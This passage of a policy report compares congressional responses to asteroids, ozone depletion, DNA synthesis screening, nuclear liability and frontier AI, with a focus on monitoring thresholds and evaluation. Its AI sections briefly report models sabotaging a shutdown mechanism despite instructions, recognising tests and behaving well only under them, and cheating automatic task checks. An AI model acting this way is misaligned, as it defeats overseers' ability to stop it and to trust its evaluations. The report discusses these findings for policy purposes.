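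Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, timed those dips and checked the result with radar. Before the impact, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. Afterwards it took 33 minutes less, give or take a minute. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) cites a refined figure of 33.24 minutes. NASA had set the minimum for success at a change of 73 seconds.

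The predictions had ranged widely. If Dimorphos had simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, its orbit would have shortened by about 7 minutes. Some simulations gave more than 40, because debris flying back out of the crater gives the asteroid an extra push. Physicists express this extra push as a factor, β, which in simplified form is:

*momentum gained by the asteroid = β × momentum of the spacecraft*

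A β of 1 means that the debris added no momentum. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) puts DART's β somewhere between 2.2 and 4.9. The range is wide because nobody knew how dense Dimorphos was. The timing of its orbit shows how much its speed changed, but if the moonlet is twice as dense, the same change in speed took twice as much momentum. The European Space Agency launched the Hera spacecraft in 2024, partly to measure the moonlet's mass.

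DART hit only one moonlet, and an asteroid with a different structure might throw out less debris and move less. Time is a bigger constraint. According to an estimate in Physics Today, a spacecraft like DART would need at least ten years' warning to reach a threatening asteroid and push it far enough off course. Nicky Fox, NASA's head of science, included this condition when she told the House hearing of May 2025 that humans could prevent an impact ["with enough warning time"](*NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*).

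Deflecting an object wider than 300 metres would probably take a nuclear explosion. Modelling suggests that an existing weapon could divert an object up to 1 kilometre wide, but as of 2017 nobody had proposed a test. When the American weapons laboratories sought approval for asteroid research, some National Security Council staff suspected a pretext for resuming nuclear tests. Experts also disagreed about whether to keep a spacecraft ready. Joseph Nuth, a NASA scientist, wanted one built in advance for several hundred million dollars. Lindley Johnson, who ran NASA's planetary defence office, thought it would probably go out of date unused and preferred to spend the money on the search.

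Congress set its survey goal 17 years before anyone showed that deflection could work. Detection was enough to start with because the search is useful by itself. It usually finds nothing on course to hit Earth, and if it does find a smaller object that is, people can at least leave the area where it will land.

### Ozone: a ban before the substitutes were ready

Ozone depletion shows what happens when a remedy burdens an industry, although the harm was gradual rather than rare. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them down and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

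If CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, the remedy was to stop making them. A law could name the chemicals by formula, set a date for production to end and put the Environmental Protection Agency in charge. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and researchers were still arguing about its cause when 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

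The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988. This is better evidence of cross-party support than most of the votes on asteroids, because senators were voting on the treaty alone. Congress went further in Title VI of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which ordered an end to American CFC production by 2000. The final bill passed the House by 401 to 25 and the Senate by 89 to 10, but it also dealt with smog, acid rain and toxic air pollution, so those margins are weaker evidence of agreement on ozone.

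People who have studied the treaty disagree about whether substitutes for CFCs made regulation possible or regulation produced the substitutes. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments set the cuts first, which created a market for alternatives that companies had had no reason to develop. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), put more weight on the strategy of DuPont, the largest producer. They argue that DuPont came to support international controls partly because it expected to profit from selling the replacements.

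Spray cans already had cheap alternatives to CFCs, such as pumps and other propellant gases, before the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but refrigerators did not. DuPont had looked for new refrigerants in the 1970s and cut back the work around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them.

The dates support Benedick on the treaty. Ten days before the Senate voted, DuPont's chairman was still rejecting calls for a complete halt, and the company did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until ten days after the vote. But DuPont had already committed to stopping by the time Congress passed Title VI, so substitutes probably made the 1990 law easier to pass. In 1988 senators had no finished replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators, though they had good reason to think that chemists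 could make one.

### Screening orders for DNA

Screening orders for synthetic DNA comes closest to a defined remedy for deliberately caused pandemics. Companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories, and a malicious customer could try to buy the parts of a dangerous virus. In 2006 the Guardian newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that hadn't vetted the order properly.

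In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack says that a careful supplier of synthetic DNA compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, wants Congress to make screening compulsory because a supplier that skips it can win the order. According to ARI (2026), researchers posing as customers found several American companies willing to ship fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions.

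Screening began as an industry practice. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. President Trump ordered a replacement for that policy in May 2025, and the White House published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

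The new policy is stricter. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), using software that NIST, the government's standards agency, has verified. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy doesn't cover private buyers and that a later administration could revise it. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

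Only Congress can cover the whole market, and its members have been introducing bills since 2023. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists most of them. Two bill trackers add to that list: PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) covers the latest House bill, and BillTrack50 (2026) records the last step on H.R. 3029.

| Bill | Introduced | Sponsors | Latest known status |
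|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act (S. 2356) | July 2023 | Hickenlooper (D), Budd (R) | Expired January 2025 |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act (H.R. 4702, S. 2400) | July 2023 | Eshoo (D), Markey (D) | Expired January 2025 |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 9194) | August 2024 | Caraveo (D), McCormick (R) | Expired January 2025 |
| The same, reintroduced (H.R. 3029) | April 2025 | Salinas (D), McCormick (R) | Passed House July 2026; in Senate committee |
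| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | January 2026 | Cotton (R), Klobuchar (D) | In Senate committee |
| H.R. 10197 | August 2026 | Members of both parties | In House committee |

H.R. 3029, the only bill to pass either chamber, would require NIST to research screening methods, convene a group of companies and scientists, and report to Congress. The House passed it on a voice vote after a short debate in which no one spoke against it. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who managed the debate, assured members that it ["does not create a new regulatory regime"](Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026)).

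Cotton and Klobuchar's bill, U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), comes much closer to a defined fix. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. Commerce would keep the list of dangerous sequences, and auditors would test suppliers with fake orders at random intervals. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. A 2023 bill also required this, but both its sponsors were Democrats.

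The bill has no numerical target like the one for asteroids, but Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose two in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also concede that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped, and this doubt carries some weight because they work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects. Scientists can now assemble genomes from fragments too short for many existing checks, and AI can help disguise a dangerous sequence.

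Experts therefore agree that screening helps but disagree on how long today's methods will stay effective. Cotton and Klobuchar's bill would address this by requiring Commerce to review its rules at least every two years. In June 2026, 69 AI and national security leaders, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, urged Congress to make screening mandatory, according to a biotechnology commission that Congress set up (NSCEB, 2026). Yet after more than three years of bills, Congress still hasn't done so, even though the remedy is specific enough to write into law and has unusually broad support, from industry and from sponsors in both parties.

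### Remedies proposed for AI

None of the main remedies proposed for frontier AI passes all three tests as clearly as the asteroid search did. Most of them depend at some point on testing models before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, found that such testing had become harder, partly because models have become better at telling a test from real use. Good behaviour in a test may therefore not carry over to real use.

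Shutdown capability comes closest to a remedy that a law can name. A law can require a company to be able to stop its model within a set time, and an inspector can order a drill. Few engineers doubt that a company can switch off a model on its own servers, but this might not contain a model that had copied itself elsewhere or whose weights someone had stolen. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall them. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when told not to. A switch outside the model's reach would avoid that problem, but someone would still have to notice the danger in time.

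**Independent audits** are also easy to write into law, with a yearly deadline and a named auditor. They can show whether a company did what it promised, but experts don't agree that keeping those promises would prevent a catastrophe. There is also no accepted method for the harder judgment of whether a model is safe enough. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the idea of licensed private verifiers, writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but can't say "when we've tested enough to call a system safe".

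A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British regulators have long required one from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Congress could easily order AI companies to file them, and the filing would be a clear end point. But a regulator would need to be able to tell whether a persuasive case was also sound. Engineers can support an oil platform's safety case with failure rates for valves and pumps, but nobody has comparable figures for loss of control of an advanced model.

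**Licensing** has the same gap, because a licence is only as good as the test for granting it. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill leaves open whether to use licensing. On this point, it requires the Energy Department to study the options and recommend a permanent system, which might include licensing, technical standards or a new agency, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The post welcomes the bill as a way of learning enough to act later. It gives its author's own views, not those of MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence.

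A **ban on superintelligence** looks most like the ozone remedy, because a system that nobody builds can't do any harm. But while chemists can test a canister for CFCs, there is no agreed test for the superintelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill would ban. The ban would also need to work abroad. A post MIRI published about the Hawley–Blumenthal bill argues that restraining US developers would not be enough, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that did not join.

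Asteroid defence started with detection, but that approach doesn't transfer easily to AI either. Once astronomers have found an asteroid and worked out its orbit, they can usually rule out an impact for the next century. An evaluator who finds nothing wrong with an AI model has learned only how that model behaves under those tests, and has to start again with the next model.

### Ordering a process before the technique exists

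Supporters of AI legislation can reply that Congress has often regulated a technology before engineers knew how to make it safe. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating crashes while designers were still learning why aircraft failed. Congress didn't tell designers how to build a safe wing, and the standards improved as evidence accumulated.

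Drug law developed in much the same way. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. It left the choice of tests largely to scientists and regulators. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required companies to show that their drugs work, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The Food and Drug Administration didn't define that phrase in detailed rules until 1970.

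Hadfield applies this reasoning to AI. She wants Congress to license private verifiers now because "the tests don't exist yet". Guaranteed demand would attract money and talent to a field that a few small organisations sustain. The government would set the level of acceptable risk. Hadfield helped develop the idea and so has a stake in it, but her reasoning resembles Benedick's account of CFC substitutes, in which regulation came first and the technology followed.

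Mehta and Hopkins warn that without reliable ways to measure whether a DNA screening tool works, a mandate can turn into a paperwork exercise with little security value. An AI law could likewise name a task and a body to do it, but set an end point only for the paperwork. The verifier could then file every report on time without anyone knowing whether the models were safe.

Aviation and drug regulators also had a steady supply of failures to learn from. After a fatal crash, investigators worked out the cause and other aircraft became safer. Smaller AI incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, can serve the same purpose if companies report them fully, which is a good argument for the reporting rules in the FRONTIER Act. But these incidents may reveal less about an unprecedented catastrophe. And in 1986 DuPont had promising chemicals to develop, whereas AI researchers don't yet agree on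 what kind of test could show that an advanced model is safe.

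## Monitoring that is cheap and trusted

The asteroid search is an example of monitoring, which means regularly measuring a danger to see whether it is growing and whether people are obeying the law meant to contain it. Legislators have little other evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

Monitoring is most useful to a legislator when it is cheap, its data are public, both parties accept its results, and a threshold fixed in advance determines when somebody has to act.

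Appropriators weigh programmes against each other every year, and a cheap one is safer because cutting it saves too little to be worth a fight. Public data matter because the agency that measures a danger usually also wants a bigger budget. Members of Congress can't check its claims themselves, but outside experts can if they have the data. If the parties don't accept the results, they will argue about whether the danger is real whenever they debate a remedy.

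A threshold mainly protects officials. Without one, critics can accuse them of causing panic if they issue a warning, or of a cover-up if they wait. Officials who follow a fixed rule have a defence against both charges, and Congress doesn't have to vote in the middle of a scare.

### How the system handled 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a NASA-funded telescope in Chile reported a new asteroid, 2024 YR4. It was probably 40 to 90 metres wide, too small to count towards the 140-metre goal. But an object at the upper end of that range could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025).

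The report went to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects asteroid sightings. Its director told the House hearing of May 2025 that it processes more than 50 million observations a year from 2,600 observatories in 80 countries (*NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*). The centre works out a first orbit, publishes it and passes it to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. There an automated system called Sentry projects the orbit a century ahead and lists any object that might hit the Earth. Sentry listed 2024 YR4 on 31 December, with a possible impact on 22 December 2032.

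For most new objects, the odds of impact fall to zero within days. For 2024 YR4, they rose past 1 percent in January. NASA's rules require it to notify the White House, Congress and other agencies when the odds reach that level for any object wider than 10 metres. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies that NASA coordinates, uses the same thresholds to warn the United Nations, and it sent its notice on 29 January. The UN's space office then notified all member states, for the first time since the General Assembly endorsed the arrangement in 2015, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near earth asteroids*.

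More serious steps have higher thresholds. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies discuss how to deflect or study a threatening asteroid, becomes active only when the chance of impact is above 1 percent and the asteroid is larger than 50 metres. It considered 2024 YR4 and decided it was too early to act. Governments start planning for an impact when the odds pass 10 percent. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *20th IAWN Mtg Summary* (2025) records an agreement to send another notice if the odds rose above 10 percent, fell below 1 percent, or were still above 1 percent when the asteroid faded from view in about April.

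The odds changed quickly in February. These figures come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and from the warning network's two notices, the second of which was the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025):

| Date in 2025 | Estimated odds of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | |
| 29 January | 1.3% | First formal notice |
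| 18 February | 3.1% | Highest odds NASA had recorded for an object this size or larger |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New observations halve the odds |
| 20 February | 0.28% | |
| 23 February | 0.004% | All-clear follows the next day |

#### Why the odds rose before they fell

The asteroid's path didn't change between January and February. Astronomers learned more about it, and for several weeks that made the odds go up. After a few nights of observation, they could say only that on 22 December 2032 the asteroid would be somewhere within a very long, thin region of space, and the Earth was inside that region. In a simplified version, with the asteroid equally likely to be anywhere along the region, the calculation is:

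*odds of impact = width of the Earth ÷ length of the region*

The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. If the region the asteroid could pass through is 1 million kilometres long, the odds of an impact are about 1.3 percent. If new observations shorten the region to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside it, the odds rise to about 3.2 percent. Once the region shrinks enough to leave the Earth outside, the odds fall to nearly zero. The real calculation gives more weight to more likely paths, so the odds fell over several days instead of all at once.

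The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained this on the day of the peak and warned that the odds might keep rising before they dropped to zero. A rise is still informative, because the odds for an asteroid that is going to hit also rise, and then continue towards 100 percent. If the calculations are sound, about 3 in every 100 asteroids that reach 3.1 percent will hit.

A small chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon remained for another year. It had reached about 4 percent when the asteroid faded from view, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) describes how astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to rule out an impact. NASA (2026) now expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon.

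#### How far the trust goes

The first notice went out nine days after Donald Trump returned to office. NASA's acting administrator chaired a meeting with officials from other agencies who were so new to their jobs that NASA had to explain the situation, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). None of them had to decide whether a warning was wise, because NASA had set a 1 percent threshold in a policy directive years earlier. Congress never voted on that figure, so a threshold can work without being in a statute.

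The results were also easy to check because NASA, ESA and a third group, NEODyS, each calculated the odds from shared observations. At the peak, NASA's figure was 3.1 percent and ESA's was 2.8 percent, but the difference didn't affect what anyone had to do. Members of both parties supported the programme at the May hearing, where Haridopolos cited a 2023 Pew poll in which 60 percent of Americans called watching for dangerous asteroids a top priority for NASA. Only 12 percent said the same of sending people to the Moon.

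But this was an easy test of trust. The area at risk stretched from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia, and the alarm ended within a month. Nobody lost money because of the result, so nobody had a reason to attack the calculation.

The timing was also lucky. Astronomers expected that if the odds were still above 1 percent in April 2025, they would have to wait until June 2028 for another good look. That would have left four and a half years before the possible impact, less than half the warning time a mission like DART would probably need.

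### What the watching costs

NASA's ground-based programme had $41 million in fiscal 2025, less than 0.2 percent of the agency's budget. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, this pays for survey telescopes, the Minor Planet Center, orbit calculations, follow-up observations and some research on deflection.

The space telescope, NEO Surveyor, costs much more than the ground programme while NASA is building it. For fiscal 2026 the White House requested $266.3 million and Congress provided $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The $300 million is about seven times the annual cost of the ground programme. For fiscal 2027 the House spending committee proposed at least $283.7 million, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The telescope's full cost of $1.6 billion would pay for 39 years of the ground programme.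 NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) projects that the telescope's annual cost will fall after launch, to about $37 million in fiscal 2028.

Congress kept the cheap monitoring going for decades, while the expensive telescope, which would do far more to meet the goal, ran short of money. The ground programme looks cheaper than it is because it borrows equipment that others paid for. A large European telescope in Chile made the observations that halved the odds on 19 February, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). Webb, which was also borrowed, cost about $10 billion.

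### Who tests frontier AI, and who sees the results

The nearest equivalent of an asteroid survey for frontier AI is evaluation, or giving a model tasks and recording what it can do and how it behaves. Companies test their own models and usually publish a summary, often called a system card, when they release one. The companies decide what the summary includes, though California's law now requires some disclosure.

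Two governments also run tests, through the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the larger UK AI Security Institute. Both bodies test unreleased models by agreement with the companies, and neither can force a company to hand one over. They publish some findings and give others only to the developer or to security officials. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, publishes much of its work but also needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

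There are decent reasons to keep AI tests secret. A published test of whether a model can help make a weapon might itself help someone make one, and developers could train on the answers, deliberately or not. But a member of Congress who doubts a secret test's result usually can't ask an outside expert to repeat it. With asteroids, anyone with the right training can recalculate an orbit from the Minor Planet Center's data.

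AI evaluation is inexpensive by federal standards. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in fiscal 2024, a quarter of what NASA's ground programme receives. The British institute has put its budget at £66 million a year, or roughly $90 million. Running standard tests costs much less. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine sets of tasks, with 21,730 attempts, for about $40,000.

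Testing the most capable models costs more because testers have to measure how hard the tasks are for people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. As models improve, the tasks have to get longer. Suppose testers wanted 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 270 hours, with three people attempting each one at $100 an hour. This would cost about $4 million, only a tenth of the yearly cost of the ground asteroid programme. But each attempt would take nearly seven working weeks, and the developer might have released a newer model before the results were ready.

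### Eleven hours or 270

AI evaluation is much worse at producing results that both parties could accept. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Testers give a model many software tasks, note how long each takes a skilled person, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

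In June 2026 METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from about 11 hours, if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, to more than 270 hours, if they count as successes. A model cheats when it passes a task's automatic check without doing the work as intended. METR called none of the estimates robust.

METR's low estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is equivalent to a day and a half of skilled work, and its high estimate is nearly seven weeks, about 25 times as long. A senator who wanted strict rules and a senator who wanted none could each quote these figures accurately. When NASA and ESA disagreed about 2024 YR4, by contrast, the higher figure was only about a tenth above the lower.

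Even METR's low estimate shows a very large change since 2023, when the best models could reliably do only tasks that take people a few minutes. The trend is much clearer than the exact level, but a law that takes effect at a set level of capability requires an accurate measurement of that level.

A time horizon also measures a model's ability, not its danger. A criminal using a less capable model might do more harm than a careful company using one that can do a week of programming.

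Some AI models can tell a test from real use, which makes their test results even harder to trust. Astronomers don't have this problem, because pointing a telescope at an asteroid doesn't affect its orbit. Running more tests on a model doesn't necessarily help, since it could recognise all of them and behave well each time. Researchers can try to make tests more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, but these methods are still new.

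### What is easier to watch

Supporters of AI legislation can reply that regulators don't need to measure danger directly. Regulators can observe some things about the industry fairly cheaply, including the computing power companies use to train models, the data centres that supply it, and incidents.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model:

*training compute = number of chips × operations per second on each chip × seconds of training*

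Companies already keep these records for their own purposes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A regulator could learn of a planned run of this size before the model existed. Evaluators can't give that much warning because they need a model to test.

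But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training its base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold, though this leaves out earlier experiments. Measuring compute also doesn't show how a model behaves or whether anyone has stolen a copy.

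Large data centres are hard to hide. They need power lines, cooling equipment and permits, and the research group Epoch AI estimates their size partly from satellite photographs. Such estimates would help a government judge who could train a very large model, including in a country that wouldn't answer questions. They wouldn't show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, since the same building can do both. They would also miss a developer who spread the work over many smaller sites.

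Incident reports come closest to showing real danger, because they describe what models did outside a planned test or when a test went wrong. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a large group of agents could coordinate an attack, which legislators would have found hard to believe from a test score. But reports cover only what a company notices and admits, so a model that was good at hiding its actions would generate few of them. The number of reports can also rise because companies are looking harder, even if models are getting safer.

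Such monitoring has already lapsed once. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the government any model they trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and any very large computing cluster. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. Nine days later NASA issued its notice about the asteroid 2024 YR4 under a directive that, like Biden's order, was not a statute. The asteroid rule survived the change of government because nobody had a reason to remove it, whereas the AI rule put a duty on companies and was part of a policy Trump had promised to repeal.

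### What the thresholds measure

Most of the numbers in the bills in Congress determine which companies a law covers. The table separates those numbers from the events that would make the government act.

| Rule | What it covers | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid directive | Objects wider than 10 metres | A 1% chance of impact |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for richer companies | The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
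| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in a year | One of four kinds of incident, such as an unintended act that kills 10 people |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations | A developer plans to release a model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Systems with a list of advanced abilities | A regulator decides that a system has them |

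The FRONTIER Act sets its computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the Kill Switch Act sets its at $100 million. The two are close at the moment, since a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million at $2 an hour for each H100. They will move apart as computing gets cheaper and $100 million buys more operations. Unless the Department of Homeland Security adjusts its definition, the Kill Switch Act will stop covering some models that the FRONTIER Act still covers. Revenue is a weaker guide to danger than either threshold, since a company can build a dangerous model before earning anything from it.

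An auditor could check all of these coverage numbers, but none of them shows that a model is dangerous. The triggers do concern danger, but they depend on judgment or on harm that has already happened. Ten deaths is a clear threshold, but a regulator who waits for it is too late to prevent them. No bill has an equivalent of the 1 percent rule, a measured level of risk at which the government must act before anyone is hurt.

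Some companies have tried to set their own danger thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with biological and other weapons. Such caution is sensible when measurement is poor, but a company may end up taking precautions against a danger that doesn't exist. Anthropic also measured the model and judged the results itself, so it could have reached a more convenient answer.

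A threshold that triggers more drastic action needs a more accurate measurement. A 1 percent chance of an asteroid impact triggers only messages and more observations, so false warnings do little harm, even though about 99 in 100 will be false. Congress could copy this for AI by requiring companies to notify the government of large training runs, surprising test results and minor incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require some of this. The Act's emergency order would need a more accurate measurement because it could stop a company from selling or even using a model worth billions of dollars. The company could challenge the order in court, where its lawyers could use a range as wide as METR's 11 to 270 hours to argue that the measurement is too uncertain.

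## Who pays and who objects

A company that could lose billions of dollars to an emergency order has a strong reason to oppose the law before Congress passes it, whereas no company had a reason to oppose the asteroid search.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave the standard account of why this matters in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many, which gives four kinds of politics:

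- In client politics, a few people gain a lot and everyone else pays a little. The few lobby hard, and nobody loses enough to resist. The example in Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a teaching slide, is spending on rivers and harbours.
- In majoritarian politics, almost everyone gains and almost everyone pays, as with Social Security. No group has much reason to organise, so the result depends mostly on whether the policy is popular.
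- In interest-group politics, one organised group gains at another's expense, as when telephone companies fight over telecommunications law.
- In entrepreneurial politics, most people gain a little and a few pay a lot. The few organise against the policy, so it usually needs an "entrepreneur" who can rouse everyone else.

The cases in this report fall into three of the four kinds:

| Policy | Who gains | Who pays | Kind of politics |
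|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | Everyone; some laboratories and contractors | Taxpayers | Majoritarian, partly client |
| Securing Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991 | Everyone; some contractors | Taxpayers | Majoritarian, partly client |
| CFC phase-out | Everyone | CFC makers and users | Entrepreneurial |
| Compulsory DNA screening | Everyone; suppliers that already screen | Other DNA suppliers | Entrepreneurial |
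| Chemical plant security | People who live near plants | Plant owners | Entrepreneurial |
| Limits on nuclear liability | Reactor owners and makers | Taxpayers and possible victims | Client |
| Frontier AI oversight | Everyone | A few rich companies | Entrepreneurial |

A law can pass even when its costs are concentrated. Congress phased out CFCs despite their makers' early resistance. In 1966, after Ralph Nader's campaign against carmakers, it imposed safety standards on them, and no member of either chamber voted against the first version of the bill. But of the three other entrepreneurial policies in the table, one lapsed and Congress has yet to pass the other two.

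### Nobody profits from asteroids

The main objection to using asteroids as a guide to AI is that asteroids are a natural hazard, while AI is an industrial one. Congress only has to spend money to deal with asteroids, but to deal with frontier AI it has to restrain the companies building it. The asteroid programme costs about $200 million a year, or roughly 60 cents per American, and much of the money goes to laboratories and contractors who would like more of it. The asteroid laws may therefore show only that small amounts of unopposed spending tend to pass.

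This objection is largely right. Asteroid defence offers some lessons on monitoring, deadlines and budgets, but no evidence about how Congress acts when a rich industry objects. It does show that a lack of opponents doesn't guarantee funding, since the asteroid search was short of money for years even though nobody lobbied against it.

Nuclear power is a fairer test because it is a dangerous technology with owners. Its worst accidents are rare but could be catastrophic, and they would be the fault of a company that somebody could sue.

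### How Congress won over the nuclear industry

Congress allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954, but few wanted to. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Reactor makers told Congress they couldn't expose their companies to that risk.

The Price-Anderson Act, which President Eisenhower signed in September 1957, removed most of the risk. Each large plant had to carry $60 million in private insurance, and the government promised to cover the next $500 million. The act capped liability at that $560 million total, which was 8 percent of the worst-case property damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the cap encouraged private investment.

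Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool that the industry pays for. The current arrangement, as set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), has two layers. The owner of each site buys $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors, including those that had nothing to do with it, split the excess up to a limit of about $158 million per reactor:

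*money for victims = $500 million + (95 × $158 million) = about $15.5 billion*

A 5 percent surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, roughly two and a half times the original cap after inflation. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the full amount would take more than six years to collect. If claims exceeded the cap, Congress would decide whether to pay victims more, and the law doesn't specify where the money would come from.

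In return, the owner gives up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims can collect without a long fight over fault. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and no American accident has yet exhausted the first layer.

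#### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents they could cause. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, or about half. Supporters such as the American Nuclear Society answer that the law has helped the public at minimal cost to taxpayers. That is true so far, but any unpriced guarantee costs taxpayers little before the first claim.

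Estimates of the subsidy vary widely, largely because they depend on the odds of an accident that has never happened in the United States. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at $600,000 in 2008.

The subsidy is more obvious for the contractors who run the Energy Department's own nuclear sites, because taxpayers would cover their liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident. The department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) recommended keeping that protection and extending it to some work abroad.

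#### What the nuclear bargain can teach about AI

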